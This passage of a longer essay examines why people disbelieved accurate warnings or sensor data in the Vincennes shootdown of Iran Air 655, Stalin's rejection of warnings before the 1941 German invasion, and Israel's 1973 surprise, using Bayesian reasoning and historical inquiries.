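On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The Airbus flew towards the cruiser for seven minutes before two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and displays so that a crew can track many targets at once. For the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the system's recordings with the crew's testimony and found large differences.

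| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Transponder code** | Mode III, which airliners use, throughout the flight | Mode II, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| **Height** | Climbing all the way, to about 13,000 feet at launch | Descending in the last half minute, to 7,800 feet |
| **Speed near the end** | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| **Path** | Inside its air corridor | Veering away into an attack position |

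The F-14 identification probably began with a real signal from a different aircraft. The operator's device sent out a query and displayed any reply from a chosen area. When he selected the airliner on his screen, the query area did not follow it, and he left the area set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had flown on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The operator announced a possible F-14, and other crew members repeated it. The computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner.

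The reports of a descent are more puzzling. The crew gave the captain, Will Rogers, correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer who coordinated information about air contacts began calling out that it was descending, although his own console would have shown a steady climb. The captain's principal adviser on air defence had the same reading on a console directly in front of him, but he passed the report on without looking. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt. Three others supported the report, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached this view independently, so their agreement may have added little evidence.

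Some of the difference arose after the event. A supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but the recordings show it at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea. People who knew how the encounter ended may have remembered what they saw after the strike as happening in the minutes before it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first gave the public the mistaken version, in which the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed this out when Fogarty's report appeared.

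Poor design made these mistakes easier. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, includes the *Vincennes* among cases in which the way procurement officials and contractors developed a system set its users up to fail. It also criticises inquiries that clear software merely because it worked as specified. The query device that had to be moved by hand and the captain's large display, which could not show altitude as it changed, both fit this argument. Design explains less of the adviser's mistake, since he only had to look at the screen in front of him.

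### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the Aegis system aboard the Vincennes "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew overrode it under extreme stress. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

The investigation does not support that description. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of it that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. One crew member first labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy", and another changed the label to F-14. The system supplied a course, speed, altitude and transponder code, and the crew had to interpret them. The code was evidence of an airliner but not proof, because military aircraft can also transmit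 Mode III.

The Vincennes crew believed a false alarm that one of them had raised, and they overlooked or misread reassuring data already on their consoles. Kahn and colleagues are right that the data from Aegis were better than the crew's reports, and Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. But the crew's error was not algorithm aversion, because Aegis gave no advice about what the aircraft was.

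About three minutes before the launch, one officer correctly suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight. Seeing it climb slowly, the officer jumped up and told the captain it was "possible COMAIR". The captain raised his hand to acknowledge his colleague's reassurance but did not act on it. This is the clearest instance aboard the *Vincennes* of someone not acting on a true reassurance.

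### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty asked the Navy's medical corps to help explain why the testimony and the recordings differed so much, and it sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. In their view, the petty officer was certain from the first report that an F-14 was approaching. An F-14 that kept coming despite repeated warnings was presumably about to attack, and an attacking aircraft could be expected to descend and speed up. Under stress, he may have perceived the aircraft doing both.

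Tyler's mistake was different because he accepted that a large number of aircraft were approaching but assumed they were friendly. Bayes' rule allows a person's expectations to affect what they conclude from a reading, but it doesn't justify reporting a descent when the console shows a climb. Aboard the *Vincennes*, the petty officer's expectation seems to have changed what he read from the console, and his misreading then appeared to confirm the expectation. Anyone who relied on his report would have counted his belief as new evidence.

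The diagnosis is plausible but far from proven. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and General George Crist, who headed the regional command, wrote only that the concept "could seem" to apply. The investigators also offered simpler possibilities. The petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which really was decreasing, or called out ranges that others mistook for altitudes.

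The senior officers also disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it would have settled the issue either way. He argued that the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label, which would mean that correcting the error would not have saved the airliner.

### Why one crew waited and the other fired

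At Opana, people expected peace. The radar existed mainly for training, and the alert was over. The Army would act only if someone raised an alarm, so it did nothing when Tyler disbelieved the warning.

The *Vincennes* was already in a battle. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July holiday weekend. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate *Stark* by mistake the year before, and the Navy had then told commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable on board the cruiser. It also answered none of the cruiser's warnings, probably because its pilot was not listening to the emergency frequency. Crowe wrote that the captain had every right to suspect the contact "until proved otherwise". Under that rule, anyone who overlooked or doubted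 the reassuring data would keep preparing to fire.

People who doubt information tend to do what they would have done without it. Disbelieving a warning usually leads them to wait, while disbelieving reassurance, such as an "all clear" during a nuclear alert, can allow an attack to go ahead. Disbelief can therefore contribute to inaction, as at Opana, or to hasty action, as aboard the *Vincennes*, so acting too quickly does not necessarily mean that people trusted their machines too much.

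The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, was also tracking the airliner. Two of its crew recalled judging it to be a civilian flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca, but the officer they said they had told did not remember this. The captain of the *Sides* decided that the aircraft was no threat, noting its altitude of 11,000 feet, the absence of fighter radar signals, its projected path past his ship and the limited ability of an F-14 to attack ships. He was in an easier position because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not exchanging fire with gunboats. His judgement still shows that an officer could reach the right conclusion at the time from much the same data.

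Some crews can't rely on their sensors. In December 2024 the *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American fighter in the Red Sea after her crew mistook it for a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Investigators found that the ship's identification equipment and data link had been failing for weeks, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports. Such a crew has good reason to doubt its instruments. The *Vincennes* crew, however, had accurate readings, and the captain's adviser could have checked the altitude at a glance.

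## Stalin's rejection of the warnings of a German invasion in 1941

In Operation Barbarossa, Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with more than three million soldiers, less than two years after the two countries signed a non-aggression pact. German aircraft wrecked much of the Soviet air force on the ground, and German armies encircled hundreds of thousands of troops. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, had been receiving warnings for about six months from spies, diplomats, border troops and the British prime minister. Haste does not explain his mistake, because he had far longer to consider the warnings than the few moments Lieutenant Tyler had to explain the radar echo at Opana.

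The disbelief continued after the invasion began. According to Defense Media Network, when Soviet guards on the frontier radioed that they were under fire and asked what to do, headquarters answered, "You must be insane. And why is your signal not in code?"

### Stalin's theory

Stalin thought war with Germany would probably come, but not in 1941. *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion* (Gorodetsky, 1989) reports that he told his associates Germany would not fight on two fronts and would keep to the pact until it had dealt with Britain. He did not expect that before the middle or end of 1942. He thought Hitler would have to seek peace with London first if he wanted to turn east sooner. Stalin also believed that Britain, whose position was worsening, hoped to save itself by provoking a war between Germany and the Soviet Union.

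Much of this was true. An account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare points out that Britain did want such a war, that Germany had lost the First World War on two fronts, and that an invasion would put at risk the Soviet supplies Germany needed. Stalin's error was to assume that Hitler would draw the same conclusion from these facts as he did. Gorodetsky later wrote in *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of a new Stalin biography, that Stalin saw Hitler as a mirror image of himself.

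The theory was a good reason to think an attack in 1941 was unlikely, but not that it was impossible. How much the warnings should have changed Stalin's view depends on what they contained.

### The warnings

Some accounts of Barbarossa put the number of warnings at 87. Steury (2006), reviewing the book *What Stalin Knew* in the CIA's journal, writes that Stalin received 87 "separate, credible intelligence warnings" during 1940 and 1941, but attributes the number only to "one count" without saying whose. Defense Media Network repeats the number in the same way.

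The figure is less informative than it looks. If many of the sources had heard the same rumour, their reports together would be worth little more than one. A count of true warnings also leaves out the reports that pointed elsewhere. Steury himself cautions that some supposed warnings were ambiguous. German troop movements in July 1940 and Hitler's visit to two battleships on the Baltic coast in May 1941 may have had nothing to do with an attack.

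Hitler signed the directive for the invasion in December 1940, and Gorodetsky says that Soviet intelligence had reliable information about German intentions two weeks later. A report of 29 December gave the date of the attack as March 1941, three months too early. Early in the new year, according to the journalist Jesse Greenspan, an undercover source in Berlin correctly reported that war with Russia "has definitely been decided on for this year". On 21 June the Soviet ambassador in Berlin, Vladimir Dekanozov, who knew what the Kremlin wanted to hear, finally reported that an invasion was imminent. Stalin apparently concluded that British agents had misled Dekanozov, and remarked that the ambassador was "not such a smart fellow" as to see that for himself.

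Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, had sources among the Germans there. According to Gorodetsky, Sorge reported in April that Germany had completed its preparations, and learned in mid-May that it would attack on 20 June. Global Village Space, a news site, says he reported on 15 May that the attack would come between 20 and 22 June, and on 19 May that Germany would use nine armies and 150 divisions. These details deserve caution because Gorodetsky relied largely on Soviet and East German books that appeared 25 years after the events. In his last message before the invasion, Sorge gave no date but reported that the German ambassador in Tokyo thought war was inevitable.

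One of Sorge's reports probably did harm, because it fed Stalin's fear of a deal between Germany and Britain. After Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain in May on his own initiative to seek peace, Sorge reported that Hitler had consented to the flight as a last attempt to negotiate an end to the war in the west. Stalin ridiculed Sorge, according to Global Village Space, but Gorodetsky thinks that reports like Sorge's led Stalin to order strong forces westward in mid-May.

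Winston Churchill based his warning on secret German messages that the British had deciphered. Diamond dates the warning to 3 April, and Gorodetsky says it reached Stalin on 21 April through the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps. At about the same time, without waiting for instructions from London, Cripps gave the Soviet government a long memorandum warning that if the war dragged on, some people in Britain might be tempted to make peace on terms that left Germany free to expand eastward. He hoped to frighten Stalin into moving closer to Britain, but the Foreign Office thought such hints could make him cling harder to Germany. Together, the two documents looked like a desperate country's attempt to get the Soviet Union into the war, which was what Stalin expected of Britain. Steury thinks Stalin had no particular reason to trust Churchill, and it was reasonable to distrust Britain's motives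 here.

German aircraft also flew reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory, over airfields and fuel depots, as one would expect before an attack. This evidence did not depend on anyone's honesty, but Stalin allowed the flights and treated them as a chance to deter an attack. According to Weapons and Warfare, he knew that the Germans were underestimating his forces and wanted them to see how large those forces were. He had arranged for German visitors to tour Soviet tank and aircraft factories for the same reason.

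The plainest sign was the number of German divisions in the east. Gorodetsky cites a count that rises from 34 on 12 March to 59 on 23 April, 100 on 5 June and 124 on the day of the invasion. Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, estimated that 120 to 122 German divisions faced the Soviet Union and that 122 to 126 faced Britain. Weapons and Warfare puts the true number in the east at 154, so Golikov's first figure was nearly right by Gorodetsky's count but much too low by this one. His second figure may have been more misleading, because an army divided evenly between two enemies did not seem committed to attacking the Soviet Union. This fitted Stalin's belief that Hitler was still occupied with Britain.

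The sources also disagreed about when the attack would come, as Kirill Anderson stresses in the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*. By 21 June at least 14 predicted dates had passed, including 6 April, 20 April, 18 May, 25 May and 15 June. The only predictions left were for the next few days, and the season for an invasion would soon be over. Stalin had received many false alarms, much like the British officers off the Falklands. But wrong dates for one event gave him less reason for doubt than repeated alarms about events that never happened, because armies postpone operations and some of the dates may have been correct when the sources learned them. More German troops also kept arriving. In the last ten days before the invasion, Greenspan writes, Soviet intelligence purportedly named the exact or almost exact date at least 47 times.

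### The ultimatum that never came

Germany could not hide an army of three million, so it spread false explanations for it. In February 1941 the German high command began Operations Shark and Harpoon, which Ziemke's *Stalin Deceived* describes as simulated preparations for an invasion of Britain from France and Norway. German officials also spread rumours of an ultimatum, which suggested that the army on the frontier was there to frighten Stalin into concessions. Propaganda staff spread the story that Hitler would soon demand a 99-year lease on Ukraine, and Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, told indiscreet British contacts that he had drawn up a list of demands.

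Stalin had made demands of Finland and tried to negotiate before attacking it in 1939, so the story that Hitler would present demands first was easy for him to believe. It was also comforting, because it meant there would be time to bargain before any fighting and waiting would do little harm. Weapons and Warfare adds that Stalin had little confidence in the Red Army's chances against Germany and desperately needed the story to be true. On 21 June his diplomats in Berlin were still trying to see the German foreign minister, who had deliberately left the capital.

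Suppose a leader thinks another country might attack, attempt blackmail, or do neither. Both an attack and blackmail would very probably require a large build-up of troops.

| | Probability before the build-up | Chance of a build-up if this is true | Probability after the build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 10% | 90% | about 21% |
| **Blackmail** | 30% | 90% | about 64% |
| **Neither** | 60% | 10% | about 14% |

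The build-up doubles the probability of both an attack and blackmail, so a leader who already thought blackmail more likely would feel that events were proving him right. If he had never considered blackmail and had started with a 90 per cent chance of no attack, the same build-up would have raised the probability of an attack to 50 per cent.

Stalin needed evidence that was more likely before an attack than before an ultimatum, and by the eve of the invasion he had some. Soviet security officials had discovered that German saboteurs carried instructions for what to do if German troops crossed the frontier before the saboteurs returned. The Germans were removing their own barbed wire along the border. On 20 June the head of the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave the next day without finishing loading or unloading. This evidence fits an attack better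 than a bluff, though a very thorough bluff could have included all of it. Stalin ordered the port to let the ships go because he thought Hitler might use their detention as an excuse for war.

### How the theory absorbed the evidence against it

A belief is self-sealing if the person who holds it can turn any evidence against it into evidence for it. Steury describes Stalin's belief in a conspiracy to deceive him in these terms. Once Stalin was convinced of the conspiracy, he took the slightest ambiguity or hint of an ulterior motive as confirmation. He treated British warnings as provocations and assumed that loyal Soviet officials who warned him had been fooled. When newspapers around the world ran front-page stories about the coming invasion, he assumed that someone had planted them, because he knew how he used newspapers himself.

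Part of this reasoning is sound. Britain might have sent much the same warning whether or not Germany was going to attack. If so, the likelihood ratio of the warning was close to one, and Stalin was entitled to ignore it. But he also counted the warning as evidence of a British plot. By Bayes' rule, he then had to count a lack of British warnings as evidence against a plot, because the probability he gave to a plot before knowing whether a warning would come had to equal the average of the probabilities he would give it in each case, weighted by how likely each case was.

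British silence also made Soviet officials suspicious. After Hess landed in Britain, the British government said almost nothing about him, and Gorodetsky writes that this convinced Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, that ministers were seriously considering a peace offer. If British warnings and British silence both make a government more suspicious of Britain, it can no longer learn much from what Britain does, although silence about Hess is not the exact opposite of a warning about German troops. In June, the Foreign Office made matters worse by using covert channels to spread misleading stories about Hess's flight, in order to discourage Stalin from making concessions to Germany.

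Stalin was right that his files contained a lot of disinformation, but he had no independent way of identifying it. Weapons and Warfare concludes that he dismissed as disinformation whatever he chose not to believe. It helps to decide in advance what would count against a belief. Stalin had done something like this, because he expected Germany to make peace with Britain or present a list of demands before any invasion. He watched anxiously for both, but Germany invaded without doing either.

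### What Stalin's subordinates learned to report

Warnings also had to pass through officials who were afraid of Stalin. Ivan Proskurov, an air force officer who ran military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, according to Steury. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, and a firing squad shot him in October 1941. HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew* recounts that his successor, Golikov, did what he could to support Stalin's views by dismissing warnings of invasion as British or German disinformation. Proskurov had other troubles, including his service's poor performance during the war with Finland and a quarrel with Marshal Timoshenko, so his honesty may not have caused his downfall. Still, other officers could see that Golikov had prospered and Proskurov had not.

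An analyst could pass on every fact and still protect himself by adding that the source was doubtful. Golikov seems often to have done this, but not always. Gorodetsky credits him with giving Stalin crucial information about German plans on 20 March and 5 May and stressing its importance. On the evening of 21 June, he sent Stalin, by courier, a report from a spy in the German embassy in Moscow that everyone there expected war that night.

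Frightened advisers leave a leader worse off than if he had none. If Golikov would have called a report disinformation whether or not it was true, his opinion had a likelihood ratio of one and should not have affected Stalin's belief at all. Stalin probably saw it as a professional judgement that matched his own. Maisky had seen British intelligence about the German forces, and on 21 June he still wrote to Moscow that he considered an attack unlikely. Stalin could mistake such messages for independent confirmation of his theory when they were only repeating it.

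Marshal Timoshenko, the defence commissar, and General Zhukov, the chief of staff, could see that Germany was ready to invade. When Stalin insisted otherwise, they assumed that he knew something they did not. They also knew that contradicting him could be dangerous. Zhukov recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly he was wrong might "be taken to have coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police. Zhukov and the other marshals wrote their memoirs after Stalin's death, when they could clear themselves by blaming him for the disaster, so their accounts may exaggerate how clearly they foresaw the invasion. Maisky's memoirs certainly need checking, because he claimed to have sent Moscow an urgent warning on 10 June after a British official gave him details of German deployments, but Gorodetsky shows that the meeting took place on 15 June.

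The purges of the late 1930s had already weakened the intelligence services. The historian Jonathan Haslam, quoted by the University of Cambridge, calls the massacre of their personnel "shocking". But inconvenient reports can fail to reach leaders even without terror. In *Deception*, a 1972 talk to American military planners, Davis and Grabo complained that minority views among analysts often failed to reach policymakers in the United States because they had to pass through so many levels of staff. Under Stalin, analysts had a much stronger motive to let inconvenient reports go no further.

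### Whether to blame Stalin, German deception or the evidence

David Murphy, the retired CIA officer whose book Steury reviewed, blames Stalin. He argues from Soviet documents published in the 1990s and later that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that Stalin rejected what they gave him. Steury agrees with this conclusion but thinks Murphy accepted too much of the material as warning. Czak (2014), in *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, disputes that the intelligence was excellent throughout and finds that it was muddled and easy to discount until about the beginning of June, when the confusion cleared.

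Barton Whaley gives Hitler more of the credit, arguing in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that a deliberate deception campaign produced the surprise, according to a review in *Book Reviews*. His wider research supports the idea that secrecy alone is rarely enough. In a study of 168 battles between 1914 and 1968, summarised alongside Davis and Grabo's talk, he attributed only four of 61 strategic surprises to the attacker's security measures. Deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82 per cent of strategic surprises. These figures do not show how much difference deception made in 1941, when Stalin already wanted to believe the German story.

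Murphy also emphasizes deception, but he relies on disputed evidence. He printed two letters, supposedly from Hitler to Stalin, that he found in Russian publications. In them Hitler says he has moved troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal his preparations for invading Britain, and he promises on his honour not to attack the Soviet Union. The second letter is dated 14 May 1941. Steury thinks the letters are hard to dismiss out of hand but accepts that some people will question their authenticity. HistoryNet notes that they are supposedly part of a larger correspondence that has not survived, and finds that Murphy's brief discussion raises more questions than it answers. Whether the letters are genuine matters little, because the rumours of an ultimatum and the sham preparations against Britain would have encouraged Stalin's theory anyway.

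British intelligence analysts had no reason to fear Stalin and did not share his theory about Britain, yet Gorodetsky finds that until the end of May they too interpreted the German build-up as pressure before negotiations. Their mistake suggests that German deception and ambiguous evidence could have misled a reasonable observer in the spring. It does less to excuse Stalin in June, because by then, according to Czak, his own services had evidence that Germany was about to invade. The comparison is imperfect, because the British were reading German messages that Stalin could not, but it would be fair to blame him more for the last three weeks before the invasion than for the preceding months.

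Gorodetsky offers a different explanation. He thinks Stalin knew his army was too weak to attack Germany, and moved troops forward late and clumsily, hoping to stop a German attack without provoking one. On this view, Stalin had a high threshold for acting on warnings because defensive measures taken on a false alarm might start an avoidable war. Gorodetsky was responding to Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet defector who claimed that Stalin had massed troops on the border in order to attack first.

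Stalin's behaviour on 21 June partly fits this explanation. That afternoon he ordered Moscow's anti-aircraft defences to 75 per cent of full readiness, so he probably thought an attack was possible. In the evening Zhukov telephoned to report that another German soldier had crossed the border and warned of an invasion within hours. Stalin called Zhukov and Timoshenko to the Kremlin and asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a conflict. Timoshenko said they thought he was telling the truth, and Stalin asked, "What do we do now?" Disbelief was still part of the failure, because Stalin would surely have put the army on a war footing sooner if he had been certain of the attack.

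Fear of provoking Germany could explain Stalin's refusal to let troops take up firing positions within sight of the Germans. But it is a poor reason for the delay in camouflaging airfields, which he had only recently allowed after pressure from Timoshenko and Zhukov. Czak argues that by June it was probably too late to prepare without Germany noticing. If Germany had already decided to invade, however, being noticed would have done the Soviet Union little harm, and even a few hours' warning would have given crews a chance to move some aircraft before the bombers arrived.

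## Reliance on technical surveillance and the warnings dismissed in Israel in 1973 and 2023

Unlike Stalin, who distrusted nearly everyone who warned him, Israel's leaders dismissed warnings in 1973 partly because they trusted another source too much. They were counting on secret listening devices in Egypt to reveal whether war was coming.

Egypt and Syria attacked at 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. On the Golan Heights, Syrian territory that Israel had occupied since 1967, 177 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian tanks. Along the Suez Canal, some 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts faced five Egyptian infantry divisions. Israel recovered, but 2,656 Israelis died in the war, according to Brookings' *Enigma*.

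Four-fifths of the Israeli army were reservists, and an orderly call-up took about two days. Military intelligence had promised to give enough notice of any all-out attack, and the generals based their defence plans on that promise. The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the 1973 failure, found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

### The conception

Israeli analysts assumed that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis came to call these assumptions "the conception". In Brookings's version, Egypt was also waiting for Scud missiles, which could reach Tel Aviv and might deter Israel from bombing Cairo.

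The conception came from an excellent source, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser. Marwan had volunteered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and he stayed close to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. He handed over scores of secret documents, including Egypt's plan for crossing the canal. He also reported that Sadat would not fight without the bombers and the missiles.

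Sadat then changed his mind, and after April 1973 Marwan told the Mossad that Sadat now thought anti-aircraft missiles could protect an army that went only five miles beyond the canal. An operation that small did not require long-range bombers. In August the Soviet Union supplied the Scuds. Analysts who still held the conception preferred Marwan's old reports to his new ones.

### The alarm of spring 1973

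In April Marwan sent the code word for imminent war and then told Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, that the war would begin in mid-May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, and Aryeh Shalev, his head of research, told the cabinet that the probability was very low. The army nevertheless called up some reservists, which was expensive, and moved a few units forward, but no attack came.

Zeira, Shalev and the listening devices all gained credibility from this. According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, the devices had provided evidence that Egypt's activity that May was only an exercise, and defence leaders became confident that the devices would give at least 48 hours' warning of a war. The episode showed that the devices could help confirm an exercise, but not how well they would detect preparations for a real attack.

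Marwan may have been right too. When the exercise ended, Egypt left much of its artillery and bridging equipment near the canal. Penney writes in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a history for the CIA, that negotiations had seemingly averted an Egyptian attack that month. If Sadat did plan to attack and then postponed it, military intelligence earned its reputation for calm judgement partly by luck.

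### The warnings of September and October

The main warnings that autumn, as Brookings dates them, came within two weeks of the attack.

| Date | Warning | Israeli response |
|---|---|---|
| **25 September** | King Hussein of Jordan flies secretly to Israel and tells the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army is in position to attack and that Egypt will probably join in | Zeira and Shalev call the warning vague; the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, sends more tanks to the Golan |
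| **30 September** | The CIA passes on a report, originally from Hussein, that five Syrian divisions are ready to attack | Israeli officials dismiss it as alarmist |
| **1 October** | Egypt starts a large exercise at the canal, calls up reserves and moves ammunition forward | Military intelligence accepts that it is an exercise |
| **3 October** | Aerial photographs show 850 Syrian tanks near the front, against 250 six months earlier | Shalev tells Meir that the risk of war is low |
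| **4–5 October** | The Soviet Union starts flying the families of its diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria | Military intelligence still estimates a low probability |
| **5–6 October** | Marwan tells Zamir in London that war is about to start | Meir orders a large call-up, a few hours before the attack |

Shalev attributed Egypt's build-up to an exercise, like those it had held in the past, and Syria's to fear of an Israeli attack after it lost 13 fighters in an air battle on 13 September. These innocent explanations were unrelated, like those for the radar echo and the submarine at Pearl Harbor, so it should have seemed a remarkable coincidence that both armies were at full readiness in the same week.

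Neither explanation accounted for the evacuation of the Soviet families. Moscow had no reason to fly people out of Egypt because of an exercise. Israel had also intercepted a call in which the Iraqi ambassador to Moscow said the Soviets expected a joint attack. Zeira admitted that he found the evacuation the most serious sign, but he still did not think Egypt and Syria would attack.

Some of his subordinates disagreed. Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, the analyst responsible for Jordan, had listened in on Hussein's conversation with Meir and concluded that war with both countries was near. Shalev called him an alarmist. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports from the Agranat Commission's records that another intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack. Zeira also apparently delayed giving a report to the chief of staff, David Elazar,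 until 6:35 on the morning the war began. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, Shalev wrote that Zeira had ordered the delay. Zeira said he did not remember doing so and that the report had not seemed to add to the existing assessment.

Marwan's last warning finally moved Meir to act, but it was partly a guess, because he did not know the date of the attack. A friend had told him that Egypt's national airline was moving its aircraft to Libya, and Marwan inferred from the war plans that fighting would follow within a day. The plans he had seen put the start at 6 p.m., so Israeli commanders expected the attack four hours later than it came.

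### The special means of collection

Israelis still call the listening devices "the special means of collection", a deliberately vague name. The American author Howard Blum, whom Israel Hayom quotes, describes them as battery-powered bugs attached to telephone and cable connections under the sand outside Cairo. Operators could switch them on remotely and hear both calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. In 1972 the commander of the signals intelligence unit promised Meir that she could count on timely warning, and the few leaders who knew about the devices thought of them as an insurance policy.

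The special means ran on batteries, and replacing these meant sending commandos into Egypt. The devices could also be discovered, and in the summer of 1973 the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. Israel Hayom says this equipment had no direct link to the special means, while Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at Haifa University, says it was one of the devices, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014). From then on the army used the devices only for short tests every few weeks, and only Zeira could authorise their full use.

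In the week before the war, several senior intelligence officers asked Zeira to switch on the devices. He refused, in Bar-Joseph's account, because he feared losing them and was convinced that there would be no war. Colonel Yossi Langotsky, whose unit operated the devices, recalls a colleague telling Zeira that they existed for precisely this kind of uncertainty.

Zeira had reasons for caution. Using the devices risked exposing them, and if war was very unlikely, he could expect to learn little by listening. But he kept the devices off because he thought the danger was low, and his superiors took the lack of alarming intercepts as evidence that it was low. On the morning of 5 October, Dayan asked him whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira replied, "Totally quiet."

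### Whether Zeira misled his superiors

Langotsky says that Zeira authorised only a technical check, on the night of 4 October, and that it ended at least three hours before Zeira answered Dayan. Forty years later, Zeira told Israel Hayom that he had a document from the operator showing that the system ran for more than nine hours, until 11 a.m. on 5 October, and picked up nothing of value. He said that a technical check takes fifteen minutes. The historian Yigal Kipnis supports Zeira, citing a telegram that listed the lines the operator had listened to.

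If Zeira and Kipnis are right, Zeira's answer to Dayan was literally true. But their evidence concerns a single night, and Elazar had believed the devices were working all week. Elazar testified that he learned only after the war that they had been off. According to the commander of the signals unit, Elazar said he had twice asked Zeira whether Zeira was using every source, and Zeira had said yes. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, had also been "completely certain" the devices were on. When the commission asked Zeira why he had not consulted Elazar, he replied that he did not usually refer decisions within his authority to his superiors. That explains why he did not ask permission to leave the devices off, but not why he let Elazar think they were on.

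Bar-Joseph believes that Zeira deliberately misled his superiors, though he calls the motive a mystery that is unlikely to be fully solved. In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), he argues that the leaders' confusion about the devices is the missing explanation for why they failed to mobilise in time despite having so much intelligence.

Adam Raz agrees that Zeira misled Elazar, but he argues in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* that Dayan knew the devices were off. On this theory, Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to strike first so that Israel could stop them and settle on a new defensive line, and he trusted the regular army to hold out for the first few days without precise warning. Raz thinks Zeira was serving Dayan's policy, and he rejects the conception as an explanation of what Zeira did.

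Raz's theory would explain why Zeira took such a risk with his career, but it is harder to reconcile with Dayan's behaviour once the war began. Brookings describes Dayan as probably the most surprised of the leaders, and close to a mental breakdown by the second day. He could have expected an attack and still been shocked by its strength, but Bar-Joseph's account needs fewer assumptions. Witnesses on every side also had reputations to defend. Ephraim Lapid, a former deputy head of intelligence collection, said after forty years that he still did not know whether the devices had been on or how valuable they were.

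### What the silence was worth

A sensor's silence is evidence of safety only to the extent that the sensor would have detected a real danger. As an invented example, suppose a leader estimates from other information that the chance of war is 30 per cent, and that the devices, when on, detect signs of war before 90 per cent of real attacks and wrongly appear to detect them 5 per cent of the time in peace.

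| State of the devices | Probability of war after hearing nothing |
|---|---|
| On | about 4% |
| On, but able to detect only 20% of attacks because the enemy sends its orders by hand | about 27% |
| As likely to be off as on | about 19% |
| Off | 30% |

A leader who wrongly thinks the devices are on will therefore dismiss a danger he ought to take very seriously. Elazar said the false information had confused him further, because he knew what the devices could do and took the absence of a warning from them to mean that all was well.

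The second row of the table may be closest to what would have happened if Zeira had switched the devices on. According to Kipnis, the Egyptians knew that Israel was listening and sent the order to attack in paper envelopes. After the war Israel questioned captured Egyptian soldiers, and 95 per cent had learned of the attack only that morning. Of 18 captured colonels, only four had known two days before, so few people could have given the attack away on the telephone. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for collecting signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, believes that the devices would have added nothing to what Israel already had.

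Shapira's objection is a good argument against the claim that the devices could have prevented the surprise. But if he is right, Elazar was mistaken about both whether the devices were on and whether they would detect Egypt preparing for war.

This was more than an error of omission. Israel's leaders also had Hussein's warning, the photographs and the Soviet evacuation, and the supposed silence gave them a reason to discount all three. It is uncertain how much the silence influenced them. Bar-Joseph thinks it was decisive. Kipnis gives more weight to politics, since an election was a few weeks away and Dayan believed Sadat would wait for the outcome of secret diplomacy.

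### The Israeli and American inquiries

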